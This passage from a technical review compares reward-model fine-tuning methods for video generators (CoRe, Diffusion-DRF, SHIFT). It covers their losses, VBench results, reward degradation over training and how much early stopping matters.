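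The checkpoints where Dynamic Degree peaks aren't obviously good choices either, since imaging quality had already dropped by 4 to 5 points.

Choosing pairs for motion did not prevent the decline. When Su and colleagues resumed the slower run from step 300 with these pairs, Dynamic Degree fell to 47 within 100 steps. Averaging the generator's weights over time slowed the decline, and Dynamic Degree fell only to 58.

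### How CoRe retrains the reward

In the full method, the head trains for ten steps on fresh videos from the generator, and then the generator trains for one step. The head sees three kinds of video at the same noise level: a good real one $x^+$, a bad real one $x^-$ (static or unstable, for instance) and a generated one $\hat x$. With $\ell$ for the head's score before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, the head minimizes

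$$L_R = \mathbb{E}\log\!\big(1+e^{\ell(\hat x)-\ell(x^+)}\big) + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}\log\!\big(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\big)$$

Both terms fall when the good real video scores higher than the video it is compared with. If the head were trained only on good real videos and generated ones, it could tell them apart by detecting harmless traces of the generator, and the generator would learn to hide those traces instead of making better videos. With bad real videos included, detecting these traces is not enough, because the head must also learn to distinguish good real videos from bad ones.

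The generator minimizes

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\max\!\big(0,\ \ell(x^+)-\ell(\hat x)\big) + \lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}\Big[1-e^{-\|z(\hat x)-z(x^+)\|^2/2\sigma^2}\Big] + \lambda_{\text{fm}}L_{\text{FM}}$$

The first term is a relative target. It drops to zero once the generated video scores as high as a good real video for the same prompt, so it stops pushing the score higher. This happened on 44% of the generator's steps. The fixed target of 0.9 never stopped pushing, because the head scored both real and generated videos near 0.55 and the generator never reached 0.9.

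The middle term is the kernel anchor, which pulls the generated video's features $z$ toward the real video's. $L_{\text{FM}}$ is the ordinary pretraining loss on real videos.

Su and colleagues compared these objectives from a shared starting point, the generator from step 300 of the slower run above.

| Generator objective | Dynamic Degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
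| Shared starting point | 89.7 | 63.8 | 95.6 |
| Fixed target | 56.9 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| Relative target | 69.4 | 65.9 | 95.9 |
| Relative target and kernel anchor, $\lambda_k=0.05$ | 81.9 | 61.2 | 91.4 |
| Relative target and kernel anchor, $\lambda_k=0.03$ | 84.7 | 61.5 | 91.2 |

The paper says the kernel anchor raises Dynamic Degree by 12 to 15 points, which is true relative to the run without it. But all four runs ended with less motion than they started with. The kernel anchor preserved most of a gain that the generator had made before the anchor was switched on. Stopping at the starting point would have given more motion, sharper frames and steadier subjects than either run with the kernel anchor, but the motion may have been rougher. Motion smoothness was 96.9 at the starting point, compared with 97.5 in the kernel runs and 98.7 before tuning.

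CoRe's main results average 84.05 over six VBench dimensions, up from 81.38 for the untuned model. Dynamic Degree is 86.72, while imaging quality (64.40) and subject consistency (92.89) are both below the untuned model's. The two kernel runs in the appendix do worse, averaging 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the untuned model. The appendix is supposed to cover every run, but none of its runs has the scores in the main results. A Dynamic Degree of 86.72% is also not a whole number of videos out of 72, and neither are the peaks of 89.67% and 83.72% in the retraining runs.

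In all versions, motion increased while sharpness and subject consistency fell. Whether the videos improved overall depends on which figures are right, and there are no human ratings to settle it. Part of the drop in consistency comes from moving videos, whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.90, while still videos stayed at 0.98. Imaging quality fell even on still videos, perhaps because the generator copied the look of its low-resolution training footage.

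### Rewards with different lifetimes

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) compares how long different rewards remain useful. It tuned Wan2.1-1.3B by backpropagating each reward's gradient through the last denoising steps, and tracked the overall VBench-2.0 score. With PickScore, an image preference model, the score soon fell far below the untuned model's. With VideoReward, it rose until around step 500, then gradually declined.

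The paper's own reward comes from a frozen vision-language model, which answers questions about fit to the prompt, physics and visual quality, and explains its answers. This reward stayed useful for longer, but the generator still collapsed after about 3,000 steps.

| Reward | VBench-2.0, best checkpoint | Step | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 52.99 | 0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 49.62 | Not reported | 29.5 |
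| VideoReward | 53.55 | 500 | 52.4 |
| Diffusion-DRF | 55.38 | 1,500 | 64.4 |

With PickScore, even the best checkpoint from tuning was worse than the untuned model, so early stopping could not produce an improvement. With VideoReward, stopping at the right time turned a decline into a gain of 0.56 points. That gain is uncertain because VideoReward had only one run, and three runs of Diffusion-DRF had a standard deviation of 0.26.

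The scores are also slightly inflated for every method, because the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmark they reported. A developer can avoid this by using one set of prompts to decide when to stop and another to measure the result. VBench-2.0 also leaves out Dynamic Degree, so the curves do not show whether motion declined before the overall score did.

### SHIFT's updated motion reward

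Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, also kept the reward model up to date, but for image-to-video generators and with rewards for motion alone. One reward network looks at optical flow between neighboring frames and another follows points through the whole clip. Both learn to tell real videos from generated ones and continue to train on the generator's latest output. Unlike in CoRe, the generator receives only their scores, not their gradients. Let $E$ be the generator's squared error in predicting the noise that training added to a video. For a generated video $\tilde x$ with advantage $A$ and a real video $x$, the loss is

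$$L = A\,E(\tilde x) + E(x)$$

SHIFT uses the same noise level for both videos, so that the real video protects the steps that the reward is changing.

The most useful comparison for early stopping used Stable Video Diffusion, an older generator. At epoch 7, the version with a fixed reward scored 84.76 on VBench and the version with an updated reward scored 84.75. By epoch 9, the fixed version had dropped to 81.90 even though its reward had risen throughout, while the updated version stayed between 84.6 and 84.8. Updating the reward made the stopping time matter much less, but it did not raise the best overall score.

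The strength of the reward also determined how soon reward hacking began. At the strongest of three settings, Ye and colleagues saw clear signs of it after epoch 5, and the VBench motion score then fell from 88.09 to 83.14. At the weakest setting, the reward rose by 0.5 over nine epochs, compared with 2.7 at the strongest, and the videos changed little. They used the weakest setting for their final models.

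The models trained with SHIFT scored close to the originals. On Stable Video Diffusion, the overall VBench score rose from 84.41 to 84.69, and a separate measure of the amount of motion rose from 4.39 to 4.40. Training on the real videos alone lowered that measure to 2.69 and halved Dynamic Degree, from 0.67 to 0.33. On Wan2.2, training on real videos alone reduced the amount of motion from 2.96 to 1.94, while SHIFT kept it at 2.93. SHIFT prevented the loss of motion that came with fine-tuning on real videos alone, but it added almost no motion.
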